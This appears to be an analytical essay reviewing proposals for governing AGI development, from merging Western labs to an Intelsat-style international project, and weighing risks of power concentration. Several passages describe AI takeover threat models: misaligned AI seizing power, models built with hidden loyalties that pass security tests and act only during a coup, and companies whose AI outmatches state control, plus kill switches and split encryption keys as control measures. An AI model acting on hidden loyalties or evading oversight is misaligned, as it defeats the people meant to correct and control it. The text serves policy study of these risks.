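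The note discusses ways to make a single project safer. Many companies could adapt its models and compete to sell access to them. The project could be required to publish its capabilities and risk analyses, and the law could limit its ties to the government and its right to make money, buy advertising, invest in media companies or lobby politicians. Forethought doubts that these limits would hold, because they would depend on policy rather than on a company's need to keep its customers by selling good products. A government can change a policy, and a project with enough power could ignore one.

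In a stricter version from the LessWrong discussion, a "Pre-Training Project" would train the base models and test them for catastrophic risks, and more than five private companies would turn those models into products. The project would have no products of its own and no right to lobby. This arrangement would prevent monopoly pricing, but it would also let the project turn its models into agents for AI research. The project would therefore have the best automated AI researchers in the West, and outsiders would have to make sure it used them only for permitted work.

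*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) takes no position on whether to merge and covers what a US government project would need. Technical staff would report at regular intervals, after every set increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous capability. Either staff or leaders could trigger an emergency pause. Congress would give a board of technical experts binding authority over new training runs. Staff who disagreed could remain anonymous while someone else argued their case.

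The proposals for communication have a useful precedent in CRITIC, a channel for urgent intelligence that the United States set up in 1959. Within a year, the time such intelligence took to reach the White House fell from nine and a half hours to less than one. These measures would help honest leaders learn about a danger quickly, but they would do less to guard against leaders who were themselves dangerous, because the board, the auditors and the project would all belong to the same government.

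Forethought acknowledges that both arrangements need a competent government to go well, whether to run one project or to regulate several. This somewhat weakens its case against merging, because a government that can't be trusted to run a project may not regulate companies well either. But companies can still check one another when the government regulates them badly.

### One bad system or one good one

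Forethought puts the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%. People who think the risk is much higher have less reason to worry about which humans hold power, because misaligned AI may take it from them anyway.

Scher compares building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn that contains aligned and misaligned systems. If each project has a 5% chance of producing a misaligned system, five independent projects have a 23% chance of producing at least one. Scher thinks one misaligned system could be enough for disaster, because destroying or extorting people is easier than protecting them. Developers that use similar methods would tend to fail together, so the added risk from having several projects is probably smaller than these figures suggest.

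One of the note's authors replied that a single good project could save the rest by sharing a solution to alignment, or by showing convincingly that standard training produces dangerous systems. The author would rather have five projects, two of which had solved alignment, than one project with a two-in-five chance of solving it. This makes sense only if two aligned systems could protect the world from three misaligned ones. The author expected that they could for the next few years, but thought this could reverse once AI could design weapons capable of ending the world. If that is right, the safety case for merging is strongest late in development, which is also when a single project would have the most power to abuse.

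Scher also argued that regulation strict enough to prevent bad draws would amount to centralisation. But a regulator that can forbid a training run is different from a project that has sole control of the resulting model.

### Whether a merger is coming anyway

Some people support an early, well-designed merger because they think one is inevitable, partly because training costs are rising. Forethought replies that if revenue is more than twice the cost of training, two projects can split it and both make money. But competition lowers prices, which can reduce total revenue. If training costs $100 billion and a monopolist would earn $250 billion, two competitors might earn $180 billion between them and lose $10 billion each. The market could therefore support fewer projects than Forethought's rule suggests, although antitrust law is an obstacle to a monopoly.

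Another reason is that the leader might gain a decisive strategic advantage by automating AI research. Forethought would require the leader to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, and to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing power as its best.

The last reason for a merger is national security, but governments can be closely involved without one. In January 2025 the Trump administration reduced the government's involvement by reversing an order that had made developers of the largest models report their safety tests. In June 2026 it increased that involvement by imposing export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security, and Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers (DiMolfetta, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*, 2026). *US releases powerful Anthropic model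 Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) describes a partial release on 26 June. By 1 July the Commerce Department was lifting the controls (Kelley and DiMolfetta, *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*, 2026). The department never explained the controls (Zafar, *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, 2026).

This was a clear step towards state control, because the government had in effect shut down a leading company's best models for more than two weeks. The developers remained separate, and customers could still use other companies' models. If there had been only one Western project, the same order would have left them with no comparable alternative.

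Public ownership also became a serious proposal that summer. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes Trump describing it as making the public "a partnership in this revolution". *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI would donate shares to a public fund, that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further, and that Anthropic stayed out. In July, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026) reported that Sam Altman had suggested 5% of each leading company. A 5% stake wouldn't change the number of developers or normally give the government control, but it would give the government a financial interest in companies it is supposed to regulate.

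Others want full nationalisation. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs shouldn't own, and in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* rejects any bailout. According to InternetUA's *Якщо “бульбашка” ШІ лусне* (2026), Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue that the government should consider taking over OpenAI and Anthropic and developing AI as a public good if investors decide that the companies can't survive as businesses. Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), opposes both government control and government ownership, and treats calls for either as a recurring response to new technology.

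A state could own several developers and keep them competing, which would preserve some of the outside expertise that Forethought values but little of the independence from government. It could also create a single project without buying any developers. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct scarce supplies to national defence, might allow the government to reserve the necessary computing power for its own project. Private companies would keep their staff and existing models but could no longer train new frontier models. Whether a president could do this without Congress or the courts is disputed.

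## Who would control AGI and own what it produces

People who talk about a country winning the race to AGI usually assume that the winner stays in control of its AI. They also tend to assume that the whole country wins, although the people in charge of the AI might be a president, a few officials and the head of one company.

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), an essay from Forethought's newsletter, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%. The figure is conditional on superintelligence arriving this century and researchers solving the alignment problem. For example, if superintelligence has an 80% chance of arriving this century, and alignment then has a 50% chance of being solved, the chance of all three happening is about 9% (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.23). In many of the cases where the two conditions aren't met, it may not matter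 which people are in charge, because the AI itself holds the power.

### When the winner loses control

*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) presents the view of researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who expect superintelligence built with anything like today's methods to cause human extinction. They expect this because such a system would very likely pursue goals, and those goals would very likely be the wrong ones. If they are right, it makes little difference who builds it first.

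*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and rosehadshar, 2025), a post on LessWrong, compares a takeover by misaligned AI with a takeover by a small group that controls AI. In both cases, someone develops superhuman AI and the AI seizes power, either for itself or for the group.

Better alignment makes a takeover by AI less likely, but it also gives a would-be dictator a more dependable tool. *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that people who want power may hesitate to use AI that could turn on them. Some safety work helps with both dangers, though. An audit for hidden goals could find one that the model developed in training or one that an executive put there.

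In practice, a takeover by people and a takeover by AI might be hard to tell apart. The forum post *New 80k problem profile* mentions the complaint that most takeovers would involve both people and AI seeking power. A president who relied on AI to run the army, and on the same AI to report what the army was doing, might have formal authority over the army but no real control of it.

People might lose control even to perfectly aligned AI, because its owners could decide to let it govern. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) asks how far the AI companies' plans amount to having their own AIs take over the world for good reasons. Apart from not building superintelligence, Mowshowitz knows of no other plan that is stable and at least as good.

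### Why rulers would need fewer people

Today, even dictators need soldiers to use force, civil servants to run the government and workers to keep the economy going (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025, *AI-Enabled Coups*). Any of these people can refuse, leak a plan or go on strike.

A simple calculation shows why numbers matter. Suppose that each person in a plot has a 2% chance of exposing it, independently of the others. A plot of n people then stays secret with probability

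0.98ⁿ

This probability is about 2% for 200 people and 82% for ten. In practice, people watch what others do, so their choices aren't independent. 80,000 Hours notes that a few battalions have sometimes taken over a country by persuading the rest of the army not to intervene, though they still needed thousands of other soldiers to stay in their barracks.

AI could gradually remove a ruler's dependence on other people. Once it does most of the work, a strike does the ruler little harm. Once it runs the administration, fewer officials can delay an order or warn the press. If autonomous weapons replace soldiers, the ruler no longer has to worry that troops will refuse to fire on a crowd. After a coup, the ruler could also replace the people who helped carry it out.

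Davidson and colleagues describe several ways in which a small group could use AI to serve its own ends. A head of state could openly demand that military systems put the leader's orders first, despite nominal legal limits. A chief executive could have a company's AI workers build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models, which would build it into the models they designed. Those models might pass the army's security tests and act on the hidden loyalty only during a coup. Or a few officials could keep the best AI for themselves and use it to plan strategy, develop weapons and break into other people's systems.

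Such a regime could last a very long time. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, count power as extremely concentrated only if most people are severely disempowered and can't meaningfully contest or reverse it. Dictatorships have often ended through a mutiny, a foreign rival or the leader's death. Loyal AI could prevent a mutiny, a large enough lead over other countries could rule out defeat by a rival, and an AI-run government might keep pursuing a dictator's aims after the dictator's death.

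The political scientist Seva Gunitsky doubts that rulers can free themselves from other people so easily. In *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (2026), he summarises an argument he and the security researcher Bruce Schneier made that a ruler who automates the state comes to depend on the few engineers who maintain it. Those engineers decide which threats the ruler sees, and in a crisis they could delay the alerts and strike a deal with a rival. When IT specialists began leaving Russia in 2022, the Kremlin offered them exemptions from military service and subsidised mortgages. Officials can also resist being monitored by AI. A Chinese system called Zero Trust flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism, and local governments began rolling it back in 2019.

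This is a good objection as long as AI needs human engineers, but AI already does part of their work. And if a ruler depends on twenty engineers instead of a million soldiers and officials, everyone else still has no influence.

### Rule by fewer than 25 people

Most of the 23% comes from routes that involve a head of government. The two largest are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI, and a democratic head of government teaming up with a leading AI company.

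An autocrat wouldn't need a coup at home. A small group already holds power there, so if the country gained a decisive lead over the rest of the world, that group could control the future. A democratic leader commands an army but has to get past courts, legislators and elections, and usually doesn't control the best AI. An AI company has the AI but no army. Each could supply what the other lacks, and the government would no longer be standing in the company's way. (A single Western project would make such an alliance easier, because a president would have only one developer to win over.)

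Routes that involve only a company leader add up to about 8%, or roughly a third of the total. According to nonplus, the main obstacle is the company's own government, because officials would probably notice the company's growing power while they could still act. The export controls that led Anthropic to shut off its two best models in June 2026 support this. But those models gave Anthropic no way to resist, so the episode is weaker evidence about a company with superintelligence.

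*Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) describes how such a company might escape control. If AI greatly sped up AI research, a lead of a few months could let one company build AI far more powerful than its rivals'. The police and the army might then have to rely on that company's AI to protect them from the company itself. If the company had trained the AI to obey the chief executive, the government would in effect be employing foreign agents. Alternatively, the company could keep its best AI off the market and use it to develop weapons that threatened the US military.

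So the 8% depends heavily on how much warning a government gets. In a comment on Cotra's essay, a reader called Linch thought it much more likely that the government would partly or fully nationalise the companies and decide what their AI should be loyal to. That would shift the risk towards heads of government, where nonplus also puts most of it.

All these figures combine one person's gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates, and the ranges are wide. Small changes in the inputs can have a large effect. If a route needs four things to happen, and each has a 70% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the route has a 24% chance. At 60% each it has a 13% chance, and at 80% each it has 41%. Breaking a guess into parts can expose a contradiction, but it adds no data. I trust the reasons for ranking the routes more than the percentages.

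The limit of 25 people excludes a ruling party of 300 that governed the world forever, and a democracy that dominated every other country. The 23% is therefore quite different from the chance that a race to AGI has a single winner.

### Losing influence without a coup

People can also lose power without anyone seizing it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present both because people deliberately steer them, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people's work and thought. Neglecting people entirely would therefore harm the systems themselves. For example, farmers, shippers and baristas supply coffee mostly to earn a living, and their customers can pay for it because they do useful work too.

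If AI can do that work better, a firm that insists on close human oversight may lose out to one that doesn't. People stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, so firms that need those skills rely more on AI. Companies use their growing profits to influence laws and public opinion in favour of more automation. A state that gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits has little incentive to ensure its citizens are represented. Each of these steps could be legal, and many would look sensible at the time.

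Kulveit and colleagues think that AI could come to make decisions too fast, and on too large a scale, for people to oversee, even if each system follows its designers' intentions. A coup has plotters, and others usually have a chance to refuse to help them, but this kind of loss of control may involve no plotters at all. An audit for secret loyalties wouldn't help if every AI system did exactly what its honest owner asked. Unlike the plotters in a successful coup, the owners might lose control along with everyone else.

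80,000 Hours' guide includes a fictional scenario that combines the two. A company called Apex AI automates AI research in 2029. The US government, fearing China, puts all American AI development under a council of officials and executives. Apex holds three of the nine seats and supplies the council's AI advisers. By 2032 AI companies generate most federal tax revenue. The president proposes blocking a merger that would give Apex and another company 60% of the computing power for AI, but the council's models predict economic collapse and the proposal is quietly dropped. By 2035 the executives could take over by force, but they already have enough influence that they don't need to.

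The experts whom 80,000 Hours consulted disagreed about whether sudden seizures of power, economic forces or damage to people's understanding of events mattered most. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while people lose influence. The criticism is fair, because mass unemployment or a bad accident could lead to strikes, bans or a change of government while people still had the power to bring these about. Gradual disempowerment requires the public to stay passive for years, whereas a coup might need only a few days of confusion.

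### Who earns the income when AI does the work

Suppose a company pays a translator $40 an hour, and then an AI system can do an hour of the same work for $5 of computing. The translator can no longer charge much more than $5 an hour, whether or not the company switches to AI.

Who gets the other $35 depends on the market. If only one developer sells such AI, it can charge $39 and keep most of the difference. If several compete, the price falls towards $5, and the company's shareholders or customers gain. If chips are scarce, the price of computing might rise to $30, and the owners of the chips would collect the extra $25. Competition can spread these gains widely, but the translator gets none of them except as a customer or shareholder.

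For a whole economy, suppose that AI can replace people completely and that a unit of work earns the same whoever does it. People's share of the income from work is then

H / (H + M)

Here H is the amount of human labour and M the amount of AI labour. With nine units of AI labour for each unit of human labour, people receive 10% of the total. If the extra AI labour hasn't lowered what a unit of work earns, they are as well off as before, but the total is ten times larger and the owners of AI receive the other 90%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, because people keep their standard of living but lose most of their influence over what the economy produces. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy, for example because AI companies outbid them for land and energy.

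Earlier technologies mostly automated narrow tasks, and people moved to other work. If some important tasks still need a person, wages for those tasks could rise greatly, so the argument depends on how completely AI can replace people.

It also depends on who owns the AI. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* notes that capital is far more unequally distributed than labour. Nearly everyone can work, but many people own no shares or other capital. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in early 2026, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's computing power for AI. Investors in many countries own shares in these companies, so the profits are spread more widely than control.

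### The American labour share in 2026

Employees' share of American income is already shrinking. Their pay and benefits came to just under half of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy...* (International Business Times, December 2026).

One would expect this fall in employees' share of national income if AI were replacing workers, but it doesn't show that AI was the cause. The share had been drifting down for decades before companies used generative AI. The AI boom could also lower the share without replacing any workers. Suppose national income is 100 and pay is 50. If chipmakers earn one more unit of profit and pay stays the same, the share falls from 50% to 49.5%.

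Gross income also includes the money needed to replace worn-out or outdated equipment. AI chips go out of date quickly, so an economy with more data centres spends more of its income on replacements, which lowers the share going to employees even if nobody is getting richer. But the figure also counts the pay of chief executives and AI researchers as labour income, so it could hide a fall in what ordinary workers receive.

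Kulveit and colleagues say labour's share of American GDP stayed near 60% for over a century. Their measure also counts part of what self-employed people earn, so the difference between the two figures isn't evidence of a recent fall. Better evidence that AI is replacing workers would be pay falling as a share of income mainly in the industries that use AI most, while their output kept growing.

### The windfall clause

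Some people accept that one company may earn enormous profits and want it to promise in advance to share them. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort* (Angelo, 2026) reports that Amodei is uneasy about such concentration, but his unease doesn't oblige any company to share its profits. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that an AI company make a binding commitment to donate part of any extremely large profits, and that it sign before any company has a serious prospect of earning them.

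The amount depends on the company's profits as a share of world output, and works like income tax brackets. In the paper's example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion:

| Profits as a share of world output | Share of profits in this band owed | Owed in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $24 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $464 billion |
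| Above 10% | 50% | $0 |

The total is about $488 billion a year in 2010 dollars, far more than any company gives away now. But it is less than a tenth of the company's profits, or about $49 a person in a world of ten billion people. If profits reached 20% of world output, the company would owe about a third of them. Because the top rate is 50%, the company would always keep more than half its profits. The clause also gives the public no say over the AI.

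Companies might sign because the promise has a low expected cost. Assuming a 1% chance of earning such profits, O'Keefe and colleagues put that cost in 2019 at about $650 million, roughly 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. (Discounting at exactly 10% a year gives about $1 billion, which doesn't change the argument.) They think the low expected cost would also make signing legal under American law, because courts judge such decisions by what a company could expect at the time. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) model competing developers in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* and find that companies benefit from joining in a wide range of cases, join more often when the competition is more dangerous, and rarely want to withdraw after learning how capable their rivals are.

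It would be hard to make the winner pay. O'Keefe and colleagues worry about loopholes, creative accounting and companies that break the agreement, and they admit that the clause probably can't solve the last problem alone. A court can enforce a contract against a company as long as the company needs the state's protection more than the state needs the company. If one company earned a tenth of world output and supplied the army's AI, I doubt that a court order would be enough. The clause would work worst against a single winner with a decisive lead, because other companies and governments would be least able to constrain it.

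It also covers only companies, while nonplus's two largest routes involve heads of government. A ruler might still choose to share the wealth. 80,000 Hours suggests that AI could produce enough for most people to live better than today's richest, if those in power allowed it, and that a ruler with nothing to fear would have less reason to repress anyone. But such a ruler would also have no reason to keep a promise that had become inconvenient.

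### Taxes, elections and cheap access

Governments could instead tax the profits. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxation might be better overall, and suggest that the clause could excuse a company from paying if its taxes and clause payments together became too high. They prefer the clause as a first step because it only requires individual companies to agree, while a large tax reform needs a political majority. The clause also lets a company send money abroad, whereas a country usually spends its taxes at home. *Democratising AI* (2023) presents the clause as a middle way between taxation, which might be too weak for a monopolist's windfall, and philanthropy, which is unreliable.

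Taxes could give people an income without work, but they wouldn't restore the bargaining power that work gave them. A government that paid its citizens from AI profits would depend on the AI companies for its revenue, and the citizens would depend on the government. This might be fine if voters could still remove the government, but elections come only every few years, and 80,000 Hours worries that AI could advance too fast for them to have much influence. A three-month software explosion could begin and end between two elections.

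Present-day institutions are still a considerable obstacle. Most people with power, including most politicians, generals and business leaders, would lose it if 25 people took over, so they have strong reasons to stop a takeover if they can see it coming. Progress in AI might also be too slow, or too evenly spread, for anyone to get far ahead.

Cheap AI could also help ordinary citizens. Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, expects it to spread knowledge cheaply and fairly equally, and imagines citizens using AI agents to check politicians' claims against the evidence and the politicians' past statements. Page also describes a bad scenario, closer to Orwell's *1984*. Which scenario is more likely depends partly on how much better governments' and leading companies' AI is than the AI everyone else can buy.

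Cotra would address that gap by requiring companies to sell any model they use internally. Cotra would also have them train their models to obey the law instead of the company, with internal controls to stop a chief executive from secretly changing what the models obey. An outside party would need to check compliance with both rules, and the rules would have to be in force before a company or a president became strong enough to ignore them.

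## A joint international project modelled on Intelsat

Several governments could also build AGI together, so that no single president or company controlled it. The most detailed plan is *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which the philosopher William MacAskill wrote for Forethought and also posted as *My favourite version of an international AGI project* (2026). He is sure many of the details are wrong, but he thinks governments might suddenly want such a project and would then need a worked-out version. He models the project on Intelsat, the international body that built the first global satellite network.

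### Intelsat from 1964 to 2001

In 1961 the Soviet Union was ahead in the space race, but the United States led in communications satellites. Two days after Yuri Gagarin's flight, President Kennedy asked his aides how the country could win, and one of their answers was a global satellite network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by Rose Hadshar and MacAskill, describes how Congress set up a private company, COMSAT, in 1962 to build the network with other countries. AT&T wanted to build its own, but the government expected AT&T's network to serve only rich countries, and it wanted to win over poor ones.

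In August 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed interim agreements that created Intelsat. Members invested capital and paid for the service they used. In return they received a share of the profits and free access to the technology. COMSAT managed the system and hired other companies to build the satellites.

Each country's share of the votes depended on its expected use of the network. The United States had 60.1% and a guarantee that its share would never fall below 50.5%, so nothing could pass without its support. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5%. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so the United States also needed some European support. On budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement, so the Europeans could delay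 these decisions but not block them. In practice, most decisions were unanimous.

The Europeans accepted these terms partly because they were temporary. Everyone expected the American lead to shrink, which would strengthen Europe's position in the next negotiation, and that happened. The definitive agreements of 1973 capped the American vote at 40%, ended COMSAT's management after a transition that lasted until 1979, and gave members a procedure for setting up separate systems. Intelsat had covered the whole world in time to broadcast the 1969 moon landing. It later lost business to regional satellites and fibre-optic cables, and its members privatised it in 2001.

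### The proposed treaty

MacAskill proposes founding the project with the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential for making advanced chips. Taiwan is at least as essential, but he leaves it out of the founding group so that China can join more easily. China, Taiwan, the EU and very large companies could buy in later.

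A country that stayed out of the project would be "in good standing" if it verifiably trained no very large models without permission and didn't attack any member. It would receive some of the profits, access to some of the project's models and a promise that members wouldn't use AI to violate its sovereignty. Members would cut off AI-related trade with non-members that weren't in good standing.

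| Holder | Share of equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | Yes |
| Countries in good standing | 10% | Unclear |
| Later members and investors | 23% | Countries only |

Votes are proportional to equity, so the United States could make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. These decisions include which company builds the AI, what limits apply to the AI's goals, when to deploy a model and whether to release its weights.

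The American share of the votes could be larger than it looks, because companies can buy equity but can't vote. If companies bought the whole of the last 23%, and the project counted only the votes that countries held, the United States would have

52 / (100 − 23) = 67.5%

That is more than two thirds, so only the founders' separate agreement would restrain it. MacAskill includes this requirement in his summary of the plan but leaves it out of the draft treaty in his appendix. The list of major decisions also omits starting or pausing a training run. A safety policy that needs a two-thirds vote would cover some of these decisions, but Washington would probably mostly control the project's speed.

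The project would own the models and pay one or more companies, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, to develop them. Anyone else in a member country who wanted to train a model with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations would need the project's approval. They would also have to let inspectors check that the model wasn't gaining the ability to automate AI research. The project would fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. This would bring AGI sooner, which MacAskill accepts because the developer would be far enough ahead to stop when it needs to.

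Several security measures are there to prevent the United States from seizing the project once it has AGI. Half of the computing power would be in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. The project would also encrypt its models so that nobody could unlock them without two thirds of the founders. A technique called Shamir's secret sharing can do this. The project hides the key in a polynomial whose other coefficients are random:

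f(x) = key + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

Each founder receives one point on the curve. Any six points determine the curve and reveal the key, while five are consistent with every possible key. Splitting the key protects a stored model, but not one already running in an American data centre, so the kill switches still matter. MacAskill concedes that the US government might refuse them. In a milder version, each founder would own some of the chips and could destroy only its own.

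Like the first Intelsat agreements, the treaty would be temporary. Members would have to replace it within five years of reaching AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. But Intelsat's renegotiation worked because the American lead had shrunk. Forethought acknowledges that the United States may be less willing to make this trade if its dominance in AI is growing. Five years is also a long time if a software intelligence explosion could take a few months. A country that gained a decisive strategic advantage in that period would not need to accept a smaller vote.

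### A monopoly that no country controls

MacAskill thinks most of the benefit would come from two features, and that people should look for the most politically feasible plan that has both. The first is a monopoly on developing AGI, either by law or because nobody else can keep up. Without a close rival, the project could slow down during an intelligence explosion, and he thinks even a pause of a few months could be hugely valuable. The project could also develop the less dangerous uses of AI first, ban some of the worst ones, and protect its models more easily than several competing companies could.

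The other feature is that the project would make it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship. Each member would fear losing its power to the others, so each would insist on checks before joining. MacAskill adds that few leaders of democracies want to be dictators, so the median leader in a coalition is much less likely to want this than a leader picked at random. If each of nine leaders independently had a 10% chance of wanting it, the chance that at least five did would be about one in 1,100. However, the median leader decides only when every leader's vote has equal weight. With 52% of the votes, the American president would decide every ordinary question, so the restraint would come from the rules for major decisions and the kill switches.

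MacAskill prefers this arrangement to a project run by the United States alone, to regulated private companies, and to a project led by the United Nations. He thinks a UN-led project is less feasible and could stall in the Security Council. He isn't confident in this preference, and he worries about bureaucracy and the concentration of power. He has become more hesitant since he first wrote the plan, and now gives more weight to the possibility that a software explosion would be fairly mild and that companies would solve alignment for commercial reasons.

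### CERN and MAGIC

People who propose a shared AI project often cite CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, where governments share the cost of machines that few of them would build alone. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) cites CERN's control over access to those machines as a precedent. But CERN publishes its results and has no power to stop another country from building a collider. Open publication would suit research on AI safety, which is most useful when every developer can read it, but would suit AGI much less well, because publishing a model gives it to everyone. CERN also does not have to divide large profits or decide who may use a product, whereas Intelsat had to do both.

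MAGIC would be the only institution allowed to train advanced AI. The proposal suggests limiting everyone else's training runs to 10²⁴ operations, a thousandth of MacAskill's limit. Cloud companies would block larger runs, and members would track advanced chips and restrict exports to countries that refused to take part. MAGIC would first try to reproduce existing capabilities in a provably safe form, then expand them slowly, and stop whenever it couldn't prove safety. It would share the benefits among all its members, starting with scientific discoveries such as new medicines. The United States and China might champion it together, perhaps with a site in Singapore. Hausenloy and colleagues don't say how members would vote, and they explicitly leave aside whether governments would agree to a moratorium. They admit that concentrating safety research in one secretive place could slow that research,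 and suggest a network of up to ten laboratories as a compromise.

### A project without the United States

Middle powers might build their own model if they couldn't share America's. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) argues that these countries otherwise have to choose between depending on foreign AI and falling behind. It proposes pooling chips, data and researchers, and notes that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That figure includes people who have already moved to American companies, so it is a better guide to how many might be willing to return than to how many are available.

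Writing after the export controls of June 2026 cut American allies off from Anthropic's Fable 5, Leicht (2026) estimates in *The Moonshot* that a frontier project would cost about $500 billion over four years. More than half would pay for some three million advanced chips and the data centres to house them. That averages $125 billion a year, while Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* expects five American companies to spend more than $700 billion on capital in 2026. The two figures are not fully comparable, because those companies also need chips to serve their customers. *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* adds about $100 billion to the cost for every six months of delay.

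The project's core members would probably be the EU, Canada and Australia. Leicht doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, because they depend on American security guarantees. He also expects Washington to try to buy off individual members. Members would therefore commit most of their money in advance and lose their stake if they left. As with Airbus, governments would take the early risk and own the resulting company. Leicht intends the essay both as a plan and to show how unrealistic the idea may be.

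Such a project would change both main features of MacAskill's proposal. It would add a competitor instead of creating a monopoly, and it would restrain the United States from outside, without a vote on what American developers do. Its members would gain an AI system that the US government couldn't switch off. The think tank Chatham House considers aligning with either the United States or China the most coherent strategy for many middle powers, while *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes that they use trade restrictions to stop anyone from building superintelligence. A much smaller attempt at a shared model, Project Tapestry, gathered about 30 researchers and officials from institutions in Switzerland, India, Singapore and elsewhere in Paris in May, according to AI Productivity's *AI Alliance Launches Project Tapestry to Build Frontier AI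 Through Global Coalition*.

### Why the leader would join

In the 1960s the United States could have built a satellite network alone, and its allies put little pressure on it to share. It chose to share because it wanted influence over developing countries. That motive looks weaker now. In Leicht's account, the United States barely considered its allies when it shut off Fable 5.

MacAskill offers several other reasons. Allies could share the cost, contribute researchers and guarantee the supply of chips. They could also threaten to withhold chipmaking machines, close their markets to American AI or start a rival project. He expects such threats to become more credible if governments believe an intelligence explosion is close. But he thinks they needn't be very credible, because the United States would give up so little.

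Sharing the cost is probably the weakest of these reasons. A country that pays 52% of the bill and keeps 52% of the profits gains only if it is short of money, and investors are already giving American companies enormous sums. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that an allied project would also have a clearer lead over its adversaries. Most of that lead would have to come from merging the American companies, because the allies have few chips. In the October 2025 figures that Abecassis and colleagues use, the other G7 countries together had about 7% as much computing power as the United States.

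The supply chain gives the allies more leverage. ASML, a Dutch company, makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, and no other company can currently replace it. But the chips already in American data centres would keep running, so a threat to withhold the machines would have to come years before AGI to have much effect. MacAskill thinks American leaders are more likely to see AI as another electricity or internet than to expect an intelligence explosion, which would make a joint project less likely.

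### Detecting a secret rival

To keep a monopoly, the project must also find anyone who breaks the rules. Large training runs are hard to hide. An Nvidia H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training. Huawei's site at Horinger has the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, so it would need about a year to perform 10²⁷ operations, and Epoch AI could estimate the site's size from satellite photographs. In 2023 Hausenloy and colleagues cited an estimate that fewer than 100 organisations could gather enough chips to train a leading model.

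Better algorithms make detection harder. If they cut the computing power needed for a given capability by a factor of four each year, close to the current rate in Sytsma's report, then after two years a secret project could match that run with about 5,000 chips instead of 81,000. That many chips could fit in an ordinary data centre. The joint project would have to keep lowering its limit, which would bring more and more legitimate companies under its control.

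Finding a rival project doesn't stop it, either. China could build AGI openly and accept the loss of AI-related trade. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) instead puts the United States and China jointly in charge of a halt and lets each gather its own intelligence on the other's compliance. Without China, MacAskill's project might still be far enough ahead to have a monopoly in practice, but the pause he wants could then last only as long as that lead.

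### Whether the monopoly recreates the danger

A joint project would have many of the problems of a single Western project, because it would have no competitors to scrutinise its models or take its customers. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a successful global project could become powerful compared with any single member state. The kill switches are meant to prevent this, but the people deciding whether to use them might rely on the project's own AI for advice.

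Sharing control among governments does make it harder for one president to take over with the help of one company. It does less for everyone else. The nine founding countries contain under a tenth of the world's people, and the project's success would bring their coalition close to being a singleton. MacAskill calls the membership unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world, but thinks it may be the only feasible way to stop one country from deciding everything. (Bostrom considers such government-led bodies less practical than a widely owned company, especially if AGI is close.)

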